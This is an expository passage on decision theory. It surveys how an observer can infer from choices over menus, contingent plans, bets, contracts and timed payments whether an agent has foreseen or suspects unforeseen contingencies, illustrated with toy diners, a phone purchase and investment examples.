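- Whatever menu she has, and whatever else she is told, she would pay nothing to be told whether it is cold.

The last check shows that Ana expects to know the weather anyway. With their other axioms, this condition lets Lu and Rommeswinkel uniquely identify the hidden information. The subjective states are then on the observer's list, and the observer can tell which listed states the agent expects to distinguish before choosing. They suggest that such a method could help detect an investor's use of inside information.

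No event involving the weather passes these checks for Ben. Adding salad to the menu {soup} still raises its value to him from 5 to 7, whether the evening is cold or warm. His subjective states therefore don't fit into the observer's list. That leaves open whether they are unforeseen.

A fourth diner, Dev, knows he will be in the mood for either something warm or something fresh. He thinks the moods are equally likely and unrelated to the weather. In the first mood, he values soup at 8 and salad at 2. In the second, he values soup at 2 and salad at 6. Dev has foreseen everything, but nobody else can check his mood, so the restaurant can't make his menu depend on it.

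| Diner | Best plan based on the weather | Both dishes available | Remaining demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Cara | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Dev | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The improved test no longer flags Ana, but it can't distinguish Ben from Dev, and it still misses Cara. Remaining demand shows that the agent expects to learn something missing from the observer's list, but the agent may know exactly what that is. Piermont similarly argues that people who can't prove what they know to a court may avoid contractual commitments for that reason alone, even if they are aware of everything.

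A longer list would not remove the problem. If the observer omits an event that the agent has considered, the agent's remaining demand for flexibility reflects the observer's ignorance, and the observer can never be sure that the list is complete. If the observer adds an event that the agent hasn't considered, the offer tells the agent about it. A restaurant that asked Ben what he would like to eat if his medicine made soup taste of metal would be telling him about the contingency he had missed.

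Unlike Ben, Dev could write himself a plan that he would be content to follow, with soup in one mood and salad in the other. These menus don't reveal that difference, but Piermont's test uses plans that the agent writes for itself.

### The search for an Ellsberg-type example

Dekel and colleagues wanted a thought experiment for unforeseen contingencies like the one Ellsberg had devised for unknown odds. In a well-known version of his example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. If they assigned probabilities to the second urn, they would have to consider red and black each less than 50 percent likely, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 100 percent. Their preference seems reasonable, but it violates Savage's axioms.

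An equivalent example for unforeseen contingencies would be a choice that violates the axioms for ranking menus but makes sense for someone who suspects that their list of contingencies is incomplete. The choice would have to violate Kreps's axioms because, by Piermont's theorem, any ranking that satisfies them also has an explanation in which the agent has missed nothing.

In their survey, Dekel and colleagues explain why such an example is hard to find. An agent that struggles to work out how good its options will be may be cautious, but an agent that knows all the possible payoffs and is unsure only of their probabilities may be just as cautious.

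Suppose Ben judges each menu by its worst case, because he has no idea what might go wrong. Then {soup} and {salad} are each worth 2 to him, and {soup, salad} is worth 6. Ana would give the menus the same values if she had no forecast and judged each one by the worst weather for it. Dekel and colleagues wondered whether there might be no formal distinction between the two kinds of caution.

Kochov (2018), in *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies*, uses choices made over time to distinguish unforeseen events from events of uncertain likelihood. The people in this model know that they are unaware of some events, so unforeseen events still affect their choices. Piermont objected that, in an earlier version, the options people rank already contain the events they are supposed to be unaware of. In his view, such a model describes people who misinterpret their options, not people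 who are unaware of something.

By 2001, Dekel and colleagues thought the most interesting step would be to drop the assumption that the agent knows every action it could take. People who fail to foresee something are often unaware of some of their options, in addition to being unsure which of the options they know about will prove useful.

Rankings of menus don't capture this kind of ignorance, because an agent can rank only menus of options it already knows. Piermont shows that rankings of single options have the same limitation. For any agent that knows all its options, we can add one it has never heard of without changing its ranking of the known ones, so an observer who sees only that ranking can't tell that the agent is unaware of anything.

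But an unknown action need not affect behavior in a new way. Maskin and Tirole's buyer and seller could not describe the products they would trade, but they could number them because they foresaw what each would be worth. An Ellsberg-type example would probably need an agent who suspects that further actions exist but doesn't know how many there are or how good they might be. Lu and Rommeswinkel note that their own model would generally lose uniqueness if it allowed for hidden options, because different sets of hidden options could explain the same choices.

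## Which choices reveal an agent who knows that its picture is incomplete?

An agent's ranking of menus alone cannot show that the agent suspects its list of possibilities is incomplete, because an agent who had missed nothing could rank the menus the same way. Piermont therefore studies whether an agent who may write any contingent plan it likes would still pay to decide later.

Hal wants a phone in six months, and his mother, Avril, will buy it for him. He has to give her instructions today. Suppose he knows that the shops will stock only x and y, and that his choice will depend on their prices. He shouldn't name a single phone, but he can tell her to "buy x if it is at least $100 cheaper, and otherwise buy y". If his instructions cover everything that matters to him, Avril will buy the phone he would have chosen himself, so he has no reason to pay to delay the decision.

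Now suppose Hal is introspectively unaware and suspects that there may be a better phone he can't name. Telling Avril to buy "whatever I like best by then" would only postpone the choice. Every plan he can write leaves out the case he is worried about, so he may pay to wait. Unknown prices and unknown phones both make Hal want to choose later, but a well-written plan can account only for the prices.

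### What makes a plan acceptable

Piermont describes the agent at two dates, today and the time of the choice. Each state of the world determines which options exist and how much the agent would like them. The model separates what the agent's information implies from what the agent can think about:

- Implicit knowledge: the agent implicitly knows a statement if it is true in every state that the agent's information leaves open.
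- Awareness: the agent is aware of a statement if it is aware of every particular option that the statement names.
- Explicit knowledge: the agent explicitly knows a statement if it implicitly knows it and is aware of it.

Hal's information might imply that phone z is better than x. If he has never heard of z, he knows this only implicitly and can't act on it. But he can consider the statement "there is a phone I have never heard of" and think it may be true, because it doesn't name a particular phone. Between the two dates, the agent may rule out states and become aware of more options, and it never forgets anything.

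A contingent plan is a finite list of conditions, each paired with one option. In every state, the agent must later know that exactly one of the conditions holds. The plan is acceptable if the agent explicitly knows today that, whichever condition holds, the paired option will exist and the agent will know of nothing it strictly prefers. An agent with an acceptable plan is sure that it will never have reason to wish it had waited. A plan that names an option the agent has never heard of can't be acceptable, because the agent has no explicit knowledge about that option.

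Piermont proves three results:

- If the agent is aware of every option and there are finitely many states, some plan is acceptable.
- If the agent is not aware of every option, there may be no acceptable plan.
- If there are finitely many states and the agent finds every plan unacceptable, then it explicitly knows that it may be unaware of some option.

The proof for a fully aware agent constructs the plan. With finitely many states, the agent can write a separate condition for each thing it might learn. It attaches to each condition an option that is best in at least one of the states still possible at that point, so it will never know that another option is better. Piermont remarks that economists often take such plans for granted, for example when they assume that a player in a repeated game chooses a complete strategy before the game begins.

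An agent who finds no plan acceptable must suspect that there is something it hasn't heard of. If it were certain that it had heard of everything, it would be just like a fully aware agent in every state it considers possible. A fully aware agent has an acceptable plan, and that plan would suit this agent too, which contradicts the assumption that it finds no plan acceptable.

### An option that may not exist

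A small example shows how every plan can fail. The agent's utilities are:

| State | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 1 | does not exist |
| s′ | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The agent can't tell states s and s′ apart today but will be able to later. In s it has heard only of x and y, while in s′ it has also heard of z. Suppose the true state is s. An acceptable plan would have to specify z for s′, because the agent will prefer z to y there. But the agent hasn't heard of z, so it can't write that plan. Any plan it can write gives it something worse than z in s′.

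Piermont doesn't require the agent to have probabilities. If the agent did have them, and assigned s′ a probability of one quarter, its best plan would be to take y in either state, which is worth 1. Waiting would be worth 1.25, so the agent would give up as much as 0.25 units of utility to keep its choice open.

In state s, the agent has heard of every option but doesn't know that its list is complete. An agent that refuses every plan therefore reveals that it suspects its list may be incomplete, and this suspicion can be mistaken.

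Accepting a plan doesn't prove that an agent thinks its list is complete. If z were worth only ½, an agent that suspected its list was incomplete would still accept a plan to take y in either state, because it would be sure that nothing it might discover could beat y.

### Letting the agent write the list

Many tests for unawareness would end the unawareness they are meant to measure. Schipper notes that characterizing unawareness of an event through choices takes many separate experiments. If an observer ran them one after another, a person who became aware of the event in one experiment would have to become unaware of it again before the next.

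Piermont avoids this by having the agent supply the options:

1. The agent writes a plan and names a price, the smallest payment for which it would commit to the plan.
2. The observer draws a sum of money at random from a distribution that the agent knows.
3. If the sum is at least as high as the price, the agent receives the money and the plan takes effect. Otherwise, the agent receives nothing and chooses later.

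Suppose that committing to his plan would cost Hal $20 compared with waiting. If he names $30 and the draw is $25, he misses the chance to be paid $25 for a commitment that costs him $20. If he names $10 and the draw is $15, he has to commit for less than it costs him. He therefore does best to name $20. He should also write the plan that costs him least, since he then keeps more of any payment. If some plan suits him perfectly, he will write it and name a price of zero.

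The observer doesn't have to know which phones exist or which ones Hal has heard of, and mentions only phones that Hal has already mentioned. The procedure may still affect what Hal thinks about. Piermont warns that even asking whether unforeseen options exist can change a person's state of mind, and offering Hal money for a binding promise might make him wonder why anyone would pay for it. Announcing in advance that everyone will receive the same offer, with the same random draw, should reduce this problem.

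### Why one kind of knowledge is not enough

The model needs both implicit and explicit knowledge because standard models with only one kind of knowledge cannot represent unawareness. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, illustrate the difficulty with a story about Sherlock Holmes and Dr. Watson. The dog barks if a person breaks in, and the cat howls if a strange dog does. One night neither animal makes a sound, and Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers it possible that a person came, that a strange dog came, or that nobody did.

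On that quiet night, Watson doesn't know that there is a human intruder, and doesn't know that he doesn't know it, so he seems unaware of the possibility. But the same model also makes him aware that he is unaware of a human intruder in particular, which is impossible because nobody can identify the specific possibility they are unaware of.

Ruling this out leads to the impossibility result, because an unaware agent then can't know the event that contains every state, and standard models assume that agents always know it. Dekel and colleagues show that weaker assumptions also cause problems. If we assume only that an agent who knows an event also knows whatever it implies, then an agent who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing, because every event implies the one that contains all states. If we assume instead that an agent who is aware of an idea knows obvious truths about it, such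 as "if it rains, it rains", then an agent who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything.

They trace these results to two assumptions. The first is that every state is a real possibility in which each statement is either true or false. The second is that whether an agent knows a statement depends only on the states in which it is true. Explicit knowledge in Piermont's model violates the second assumption. "Phone x is at least as good as itself" and "phone z is at least as good as itself" are both true in every state, but Hal explicitly knows only the statement about x. His implicit knowledge can follow all the standard rules while his explicit knowledge has gaps. He can also suspect a gap without knowing what is missing, because "there is something I have never heard of" doesn't name the missing thing.

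Others dispute how much the 1998 result rules out. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that any agent with real unawareness violates the assumption that an agent always knows the event containing every state, so this assumption can't count against standard models. A revised version of the assumption allows unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and finds no reason to think that standard models fail for two of them. If these critics are right, a simpler model of Hal may be possible, but he still couldn't name the missing phone in a plan.

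### A better action that the employer hides

An agent's suspicion can affect what other people tell it. After buying the phone, Avril wants to hire Hal to write a program over the summer. Hal knows C++ and Java. Avril knows that a third language, Haskell, would sometimes be better for both of them. Piermont gives a numerical example that fits this story, in which the two states are equally likely and both people will know the state before the work begins.

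| Language | Value to Avril in state 1 | Value to Avril in state 2 | Value to Hal in state 1 | Value to Hal in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Java | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Haskell | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Hal can turn Avril down and work on an app of his own. At first he values this at 3 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, the most he could get from the languages he knows. If Avril's offer mentions Haskell, he wonders what else he has been missing, and values his own project at 6 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. The increase in state 2 reflects only what Haskell is worth to him. The increase in state 1 comes entirely from his suspicion that he is missing something else, because none of the three languages is worth more than 3 to him in that state.

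| Avril's offer | Payment to Hal | Hal receives in states 1 and 2 | Avril's average | Does Hal accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ in state 1, Java in state 2 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 4 | 3 | Yes |
| C++ in state 1, Haskell in state 2 | 3 and 0 | 6 and 5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| C++ in state 1, Haskell in state 2 | None | 3 and 5 | 4 | No |

Using Haskell in state 2 without any payment would be better for Avril than the contract with Java, and at least as good for Hal in both states. But Hal would refuse that offer, because reading it would make him expect more from his own project. The best offer he would accept that mentions Haskell gives Avril only 2.5, so she offers the Java contract without mentioning Haskell. If learning about Haskell had not raised Hal's hopes for state 1, she could have mentioned it and averaged 4.

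An incomplete contract solves Avril's problem. She offers C++ in state 1 and leaves state 2 for later. If state 2 occurs, she proposes Haskell, and Hal accepts because his own project is then worth no more to him than her offer. She again averages 4. The contract is incomplete even though Avril and Hal can describe both states. Maskin and Tirole's buyer and seller, who foresaw every payoff, did not have Avril's reason to leave their contract incomplete. Piermont acknowledges that the gap might make Hal suspicious and leaves that to future work.

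In this model, an observer can also detect suspicion from a signed contract, without running a test. If the contract omits an action that both sides would strictly prefer in the same states, the person being hired must suspect that something is missing. Otherwise, mentioning the action would raise that person's demands by no more than the action is worth to them, and the employer would gain by including it. However, the observer must know about the omitted action and be sure that the employer knows about it too.

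More recent work is about how to get people to share what they know. *The Unawareness Bibliography* lists a 2024 working paper in which Piermont studies incentives for experts to complete incomplete contracts. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) adds unawareness to the design of mechanisms like the one Maskin proposed.

### Other reasons to refuse every plan

This test does not identify Ben, the diner who can't say what might put him off soup. He has never thought about the effect of his medicine, so he can't write "soup, unless my medicine makes it taste metallic". But plans in Piermont's model may refer to the agent's own preferences. Ben knows both dishes, so he could write "soup if I then prefer it, otherwise salad" and be content with that plan. Under these definitions he is fully aware, because he has heard of every option.

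If an observer forbids plans that mention the writer's tastes, Dev can't write his plan either, even though he foresees his two moods perfectly, because his moods are tastes. The observer can therefore use the test to identify someone who suspects there are unknown dishes, but not to distinguish Ben from Dev.

People who refuse to commit because they couldn't prove their case in court would also fail the test. Piermont takes a more general view and treats this as the same phenomenon as suspected unawareness, because both restrict the plans people can carry out and so make waiting more valuable than the best available plan. Anyone looking for evidence of unawareness needs to separate the two. With Hal's phone this is easy, because Avril can check the prices. In an experiment, the observer could take the agent's word for which condition holds, since an agent whose plan names its favorite option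 in each case gains nothing by lying.

The effort of writing is another possible explanation, which Piermont's model leaves out. If Hal's choice depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, a plan that covers every combination separately has more than a million lines. He might pay to avoid writing it even if he were certain that x and y were the only phones. An observer could test this by paying Hal for his writing time. If only the effort was putting him off, he should now write the full plan and name a price of zero. If he suspects that there is an unknown phone, he will still ask for money, because more writing won't help.

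An agent may also value flexibility because it can't work out the consequences of what it knows, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Piermont describes implicit knowledge as what an agent would know if it were fully aware and made no mistakes of logic. The model's agent therefore draws every correct conclusion about the options it has heard of. But a chess player who knows every rule and every legal move still can't work out the best reply to every possible sequence of moves, so she would pay to choose her moves during the game. An observer who applied the theorem to her would wrongly conclude that she suspects there are moves she has never heard of.

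Whether the chess player's preference for flexibility is evidence of unforeseen contingencies depends on what counts as unforeseen. *Unawareness of Theorems* treats some reasoning mistakes as a kind of unawareness in otherwise rational agents. On that view, she is unaware of facts about moves she already knows. But an observer who concluded that she expects surprises from outside the game would still be wrong. Giving her a chess computer would help settle the matter, because it would remove her difficulty without telling her about any new moves.

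Some agents may even understand their prospects and still have no adequate plan. *Unforeseen contingencies* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2002) models events whose consequences and probabilities people know, but which no description fully captures. A description can list only a finite number of features, and the features it leaves out always matter. The parties can calculate their expected payoffs but can't write an agreement that comes close to covering the relevant cases. They might well prefer to wait. Piermont's theorems assume finitely many states, so they don't apply here.

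Refusing every plan is therefore good evidence that the agent suspects it is unaware of something, but only in fairly simple problems, where an observer can verify the conditions and the agent can easily reason through the options it knows.

### Hedges that pay out over time

Kochov's method is better suited to people like Ben, who know their options but not everything that could affect them. An early version, *A Model of Limited Foresight* (Kochov 2009), begins with a person who cares only about the total amount of money they receive, not when it arrives. One investment pays $10 in period 2 if an early event happens and $10 in period 3 if it doesn't. Another also pays $10 in total whatever happens, but the timing and size of its payments depend on later events.

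Someone who foresees all these events can see that both investments are as good as $10 today. Suppose a person is indifferent between $10 today and the investment that depends on the early event, but strictly prefers $10 today to the other one. Kochov concludes that this person understands the early event but has failed to foresee some of the later ones.

A share in a farm might pay $10 in the third year if the crop is healthy, while a disaster fund pays $10 in the fourth year if there is blight. Together they always pay $10. An investor who has never thought of blight may sense that the crop could fail for some reason, but not see that the fund would pay in exactly that case. If the investor fears that neither will pay, he or she will value the pair at less than $10.

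Unknown odds can't explain the preference in Kochov's example, because an investor who knows about blight but doesn't know how likely it is will still see that the total is $10 either way. Caution could make Ana and Ben rank menus the same way, but it can't explain this preference either, because an investor who understands the events is certain of the total.

The test requires payments at different times. If all payments happen in one period, an option has a certain payoff only if it pays the same amount in every state, and we can't learn which events a person has in mind from how they rank such options. With several periods, a later payment can offset an earlier loss, and a person must understand the events that connect the two to recognize this.

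Formally, an option is effectively certain if the agent considers the payment streams it yields in different states equally good. An option is subjectively certain if the agent is indifferent between it and the stream it yields in any state, and the same is true of every other effectively certain option based on the same events. The definition includes the other options because a person might value one hedge correctly by luck. The events behind subjectively certain options are the ones the agent foresees.

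Later choices provide a second check. Once the early event has been resolved, the investor may understand the remaining events well enough to value the distant investment at $10, whichever way the early event turned out, despite having valued it at less than $10 at the start. Someone who had foreseen everything would have anticipated the later valuation and valued the investment at $10 from the start. Kochov proves that this reversal cannot occur in standard models where people consistently carry out their plans, and presents this result as confirming Kreps's conjecture that behavior over time could reveal which events a person foresees.

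In the published version of his paper, Kochov points out that no unforeseen event is null for agents who know their picture is incomplete, unlike for the unaware agents Schipper describes.

A weakness of the method is that the observer has to know exactly what each investment pays in every state, while the investor may know the investments only by name. An investor who has thought of blight would also undervalue the farm if they hadn't read the disaster fund's terms, or had read them but added up the payments wrongly. This is close to Piermont's objection that such models describe people who misinterpret their options. The observer could rule out these mistakes by explaining the terms, but the explanation would have to mention blight.

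### Bets on "none of the above"

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, let people bet on discovering a consequence they hadn't thought of. They add one item, "none of the above", to the list of consequences that a person can describe. It covers everything not on the list, and may turn out to cover nothing.

Their example is a choice between two medications. The known outcomes are success and failure, but either medication might have a long-term effect that nobody can describe today. Each medication therefore has three possible results, which makes nine states. A person can fully describe only the four in which neither medication has an unknown effect.

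Karni and Vierø allow only bets that someone could settle once the outcome is known. A bet may pay money if an unlisted effect appears. It may also promise to deliver the newly discovered effect, whatever it is, but only if there is a discovery. It can't promise to deliver an unknown effect even if both medications merely succeed or fail, because there would be nothing to deliver.

If the person's ranking of these bets satisfies certain axioms, it reveals both how likely they think a discovery is and how much utility they assign to the unknown. To find the probability, the observer can offer a bet that pays a prize if an unlisted effect appears, then look for the lottery that the person considers equally good.

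To find the utility of an unknown outcome, the observer asks the person to compare it with known outcomes in the event of a discovery. Suppose that success is worth 10 to a patient and failure 0, and that the patient is indifferent between certain failure and an even chance of success or the unknown effect. The unknown effect must then be worth −10. Another patient might assign it a positive value, because the unknown can excite people as well as frighten them.

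Suppose success has utility 10 and failure has utility 0. The old medication succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails, and nobody expects surprises from it. The new one succeeds with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2 and has an unlisted effect with probability 0.1. The old medication's expected utility is 6, and the new one's is 7 plus a tenth of the utility of the unlisted effect. A patient who values that effect at −10 is indifferent between the two, and a more fearful patient will choose the old medication. An observer who left out the unlisted effect and rescaled the other two probabilities to sum to 1 would value the new medication at about 7.8, and would find the fearful patient's choice hard to explain.

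When an observer infers hidden states from a taste for flexibility, the observer can't separate how likely a state is from how much is at stake in it. Karni and Vierø can because they assume, as Savage did, that a known consequence has the same value in every state. This assumption is questionable when the state contains something nobody has imagined. A patient might value a cash prize much less after discovering a serious side effect, and the patient's bets would then understate how likely the patient believes discovery to be.

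In this model, a discovery can also change the agent's sense of how much remains unknown. When explorers mapped new regions of the Earth, fewer regions remained to be found. But the discovery of the structure of DNA raised so many new questions that scientists may have felt more ignorant than before. Learning about Haskell likewise made Hal think that more remained unknown, which is why Avril found it expensive to tell him.

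Bets have two drawbacks compared with letting the agent write its own plan. As Piermont observes, the observer has to know which consequences the agent has in mind before drawing up the bets. Offering a prize for an effect that isn't on the list also suggests to the agent that the list may be incomplete, so the observer may create some of the suspicion that the bets measure. *The Unawareness Bibliography* lists a more recent working paper by Karni and Vierø, from 2025, on measuring attitudes toward unawareness.

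Halpern and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to agents who are unsure what causes what. Their basic agent considers several causal models and may accept a worse result now to learn which is right. Even after repeated surprises, it is certain each time that its current list contains the true model. An introspectively unaware agent allows that the true model may not be on its list, but can't name the missing model and assign it a probability. Experimenting alone doesn't reveal this suspicion, because an agent that is sure its list is complete also has reason to experiment.

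## Which choices reveal an agent who does not know what it is missing?

Cara, the diner who has never thought about her medicine, is so sure she will want soup that she would show no reluctance to commit to it in any test. Asked to write her own plan, as in Piermont's procedure, she would write "soup" and name a price of zero. Until dinner, none of her choices distinguish her from a diner who has foreseen everything. Then the soup tastes of metal, and she orders the salad she had thought worthless to her.

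Ahn and Sarver built a theory on comparing how an agent ranks menus today with what the agent later picks from a menu. The observer sees both. Earlier work on menus had mostly studied the ranking and assumed that the later choices would match it.

### Menus today, meals later

Ahn and Sarver represent today's ranking of menus of lotteries with the additive formula, using finitely many subjective states and positive weights. They write λ(p | A) for the probability that the agent later picks lottery p from menu A. They explain these probabilities with a model by Gul and Pesendorfer, in which a state is drawn at random and the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility in that state. If several lotteries tie, the agent chooses among them using a second utility function, also drawn at random.

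Each stage has its own set of states. Let S be the set behind the ranking of menus and T the set behind the later choices. Two axioms link them, where ≻ means "is strictly better than":

- Axiom 1: if A ∪ {p} ≻ A, then λ(p | A ∪ {p}) > 0.
- Axiom 2: for any A and any p not in A, if there exists ε > 0 such that λ(q | B ∪ {q}) > 0 whenever d(p, q) < ε and d_h(A, B) < ε, then A ∪ {p} ≻ A.

Here d is the distance between two lotteries and d_h is the distance between two menus. Axiom 1 requires that the agent sometimes choose any option that improves a menu. Axiom 2 is roughly the converse, requiring that any option the agent sometimes chooses improve the menu.

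The extra conditions in Axiom 2 deal with ties. If a kitchen offers two identical bowls of soup, a diner may take each half the time, yet would lose nothing if one disappeared. To rule out such cases, the axiom applies to an option only if the agent would still sometimes choose it after any small enough change to it or to the rest of the menu. Suppose we replace the second bowl with a lottery that gives soup with probability 0.99 and salad otherwise. A diner who always prefers soup will never pick this lottery over the first bowl, so the axiom doesn't require the second bowl to add any value to the menu.

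Ahn and Sarver prove that both axioms hold exactly when a single set of states, with the same utilities and probabilities, explains the choices at both stages. If only Axiom 1 holds, T contains every state in S and at least one more. If only Axiom 2 holds, S contains every state in T and at least one more.

The proof uses a menu made up of each taste's favorite lottery, for all the tastes in S and T, from a small sphere around the lottery that makes every prize equally likely. Each taste has exactly one favorite on the sphere, and two tastes share a favorite only if they rank all lotteries the same way. Removing the favorite of a taste in S makes the menu worse, so by Axiom 1 the agent must sometimes choose that lottery. Some taste in T must then have the same favorite, so it is the same taste. In the other direction, the agent sometimes chooses the favorite of each taste in T, even after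 small changes to the menu. By Axiom 2, removing that favorite must make the menu worse today, so the taste also belongs to S.

### Two dishes and many dinners

Suppose Cara's medicine spoils the taste of soup on three evenings in ten, and an observer watches many of her dinners. For now, we assume she learns nothing along the way. We can compare her with Ana, who foresaw that she would want salad on warm evenings, and with Finn, who ranks menus as Ana does but always orders soup.

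| Diner | {soup} today | {soup, salad} today | Dinners at which the diner picks salad from {soup, salad} | Axiom violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 7 | 50% | None |
| Cara | 8 | 8 | 30% | Axiom 2 |
| Finn | 5 | 7 | 0% | Axiom 1 |

When the soup tastes of metal, Cara would take anything close to salad over anything close to soup, so her orders of salad are not the result of ties. Axiom 2 therefore requires her to strictly prefer {soup, salad} to {soup}, but she is indifferent between them. Her ranking of menus has only one state, in which she prefers soup, while her orders require a second, in which she prefers salad. Ahn and Sarver interpret the second state as a completely unforeseen contingency.

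Today Finn values having salad on the menu, but he never chooses it. He may wrongly expect to want it later, or he may have a pure preference for freedom of choice. Ahn and Sarver suggest the second explanation.

When both axioms hold, Ahn and Sarver conclude that the agent correctly anticipates all possible payoffs. This answers part of the question Dekel and colleagues left open about their derived states, because the observer can now check those states against later tastes. But the agent may still not have foreseen what causes those tastes. Ben has never thought of the medicine, though he vaguely suspects that something might put him off soup. If the medicine spoils soup on half of all evenings, he will rank menus and order dishes exactly as Ana does, and so pass the test. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that people may have a partial sense that their understanding is incomplete, but leave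 such cases aside.

### Learning the probabilities from the orders

The later choices also reveal probabilities that the ranking of menus does not determine. The diner in the earlier example likes steak best when hungry and fish best otherwise. The diner's ranking of menus is consistent with either a one-half or a one-quarter chance of hunger, as long as the utilities change to compensate.

Suppose the diner orders steak from {steak, fish} at one dinner in four. The probability of hunger is then one quarter, so the rescaled utilities apply. When the diner is hungry, steak is worth 20 and fish is worth 8. Otherwise, steak is worth 4/3 and fish is worth 4.

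The orders alone would reveal the probabilities but not the strength of the preferences, since a hungry diner orders steak whether the preference is slight or strong. With both kinds of data, the observer can infer that losing steak from the menu makes the diner worse off by 12 on a hungry evening, while losing fish makes the diner worse off by about 2.7 on any other evening. Ahn and Sarver point out that a planner could use such comparisons to judge the effect of removing an option after the agent's taste is known.

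This method assumes that the agent's beliefs match the actual frequencies. A diner who expects to be hungry on half of all evenings, but is hungry on only a quarter of them, still satisfies both axioms. The observer would assume that the diner's beliefs are accurate and therefore misjudge the stakes. The test can therefore detect a taste the agent left out, but not one whose probability the agent misjudged.

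An observer can learn the probability of an overlooked state from Cara's orders, but can't learn how much that state matters to her. Her orders show that she prefers salad on 30 percent of evenings. Because she gave salad no value in advance, her ranking of menus can't show whether the metallic taste is a slight nuisance or makes the soup inedible.

### Other reasons for an unexpected order

An unexpected order doesn't prove that the diner failed to think of something. A diner who considered the medicine but wrongly ruled out any effect on taste would produce the same data as Cara, because states with probability zero don't affect the ranking of menus.

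A change of taste can also look like an overlooked state. Suppose Cara reads a book after choosing her menu and decides to eat more vegetables. She had given no weight to a future in which she prefers salad, so she violates Axiom 2, even though she was right about everything that would affect the soup. In this theory a state is a taste, whether a new taste comes from an event in the world or a change in the person. Ahn and Sarver mention temptation as another possible source. Someone who fails to anticipate a craving may lack self-knowledge but still have a complete picture of the outside world.

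Mistakes cause a similar problem. If Cara points to the wrong line of the menu at one dinner in twenty, each slip counts under the theory as the best choice for some taste. An observer could check whether her salad orders fall on the evenings she takes the medicine. If they do, slips and a general change of taste become less plausible explanations, but she might still have considered the medicine and dismissed it. Mark Dean and John McNeill later tested the theory in an experiment.

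### A lawsuit that makes no difference

*Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2012) shows how an observer could use contracts to find an agent for whom both an event and its complement are null. The example answers a referee who wondered whether unawareness was just another name for assigning probability zero.

Suppose someone is buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. Under contract 1, the buyer is responsible for the lawsuit. Under contract 2, the seller is. Contract 3 also makes the seller responsible, but the buyer pays the seller compensation if there is no lawsuit. With a lawsuit that costs 50 and compensation of 10, the contracts differ as follows:

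| Contract | Effect on the buyer if there is a lawsuit | Effect on the buyer if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 |

A buyer who is sure there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but prefers both to contract 3. A buyer who is sure there will be one is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 but prefers both to contract 1. No buyer can give probability zero to both a lawsuit and no lawsuit, since the probabilities must add up to 1. Indifference among all three contracts therefore suggests that the buyer hasn't thought of the lawsuit.

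Schipper proves that an agent is unaware of an event exactly when all the agent's choices follow this pattern. Unlike Ahn and Sarver's test, his test doesn't require the observer to wait for the event.

### Mentioning the possibility

Dekel and colleagues suggested telling the agent that an event might or might not happen, and seeing whether its choice changes. Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, turned this suggestion into a theory of how people choose between lists. In their example, one health insurance contract has a $500 deductible for surgery. Another has a $500 deductible for a laminotomy (a spinal operation) and a $500 deductible for other surgery. The coverage is the same, but a customer who has never heard of laminotomies may be willing to pay more for the second.

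In their model, the agent gives each event E a weight ν(E). When a description lists the events E₁ to Eₙ, the agent judges the probability of Eᵢ to be

ν(Eᵢ) / Σ ν(Eⱼ), where the sum is over all the listed events.

Suppose the customer gives "surgery" a weight of 2 and "no surgery" a weight of 8. Under the first contract, they expect surgery with probability 20 percent. If "laminotomy" has a weight of 1 and "other surgery" a weight of 2, the total probability of surgery rises to 3/11, or about 27 percent, under the second contract.

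In this example, "surgery" has no more weight than "other surgery", so laminotomies have no weight until the contract mentions them. Ahn and Ergin call an event completely unforeseen if it adds no weight to a broader description but has some weight when listed separately. An event that the customer has ruled out has no weight even when listed. An event is foreseen if mentioning it never changes a choice. Schipper notes that in Ahn and Ergin's theory an event can be completely unforeseen when its complement is not, while in Schipper's an agent is always unaware of both or neither.

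The drawback of this test is that mentioning a possibility can also affect people who already know about it. Ahn and Ergin describe an experiment in which car mechanics judged why a car might fail to start. Their answers depended on whether the list of possible causes named the components of a part separately, although they had surely heard of those components. In another experiment, people judged how likely Sunday was to be the hottest day of the coming week. Their answers depended on whether the question grouped the other days together or named each one, although they presumably knew about all of those days.

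A third experiment gives some evidence that the way a question divides the possibilities affects people more when they know less about the subject. Business students at Duke University estimated the probabilities of various salary ranges for recent graduates. Their estimates for Harvard Law School depended heavily on how finely the question divided the ranges, but those for their own program depended on it much less. Even so, a student who knows little about lawyers' pay hasn't necessarily overlooked any particular salary.

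### News that an investor misreads

An agent's reaction to news can also suggest that its view of the world is too coarse. In *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating*, Minardi and Savochkin (2016) give the example of an investor considering shares in a firm that will pay one dividend at the end of the year and then close.

| What happens | Mid-year profit | Dividend per share |
|---|---|---|
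| Strong demand, and the firm expands | Low | $4 |
| Strong demand, and the firm doesn't expand | High | $2 |
| Weak demand | Low | $1 |

At the start of the year, the investor will pay for an option to buy a share at $3. This option is worth something only if the dividend might be $4. After a report of low profit, however, the investor will pay no more than $1 for a share. No probability of expansion can explain both choices. If the probability were zero, the option would be worthless. If it were positive, the share would be worth more than $1 after the report, because an expanding firm also has low profit at mid-year. With equal chances of expansion and weak demand, for example, the share would be worth $2.50.

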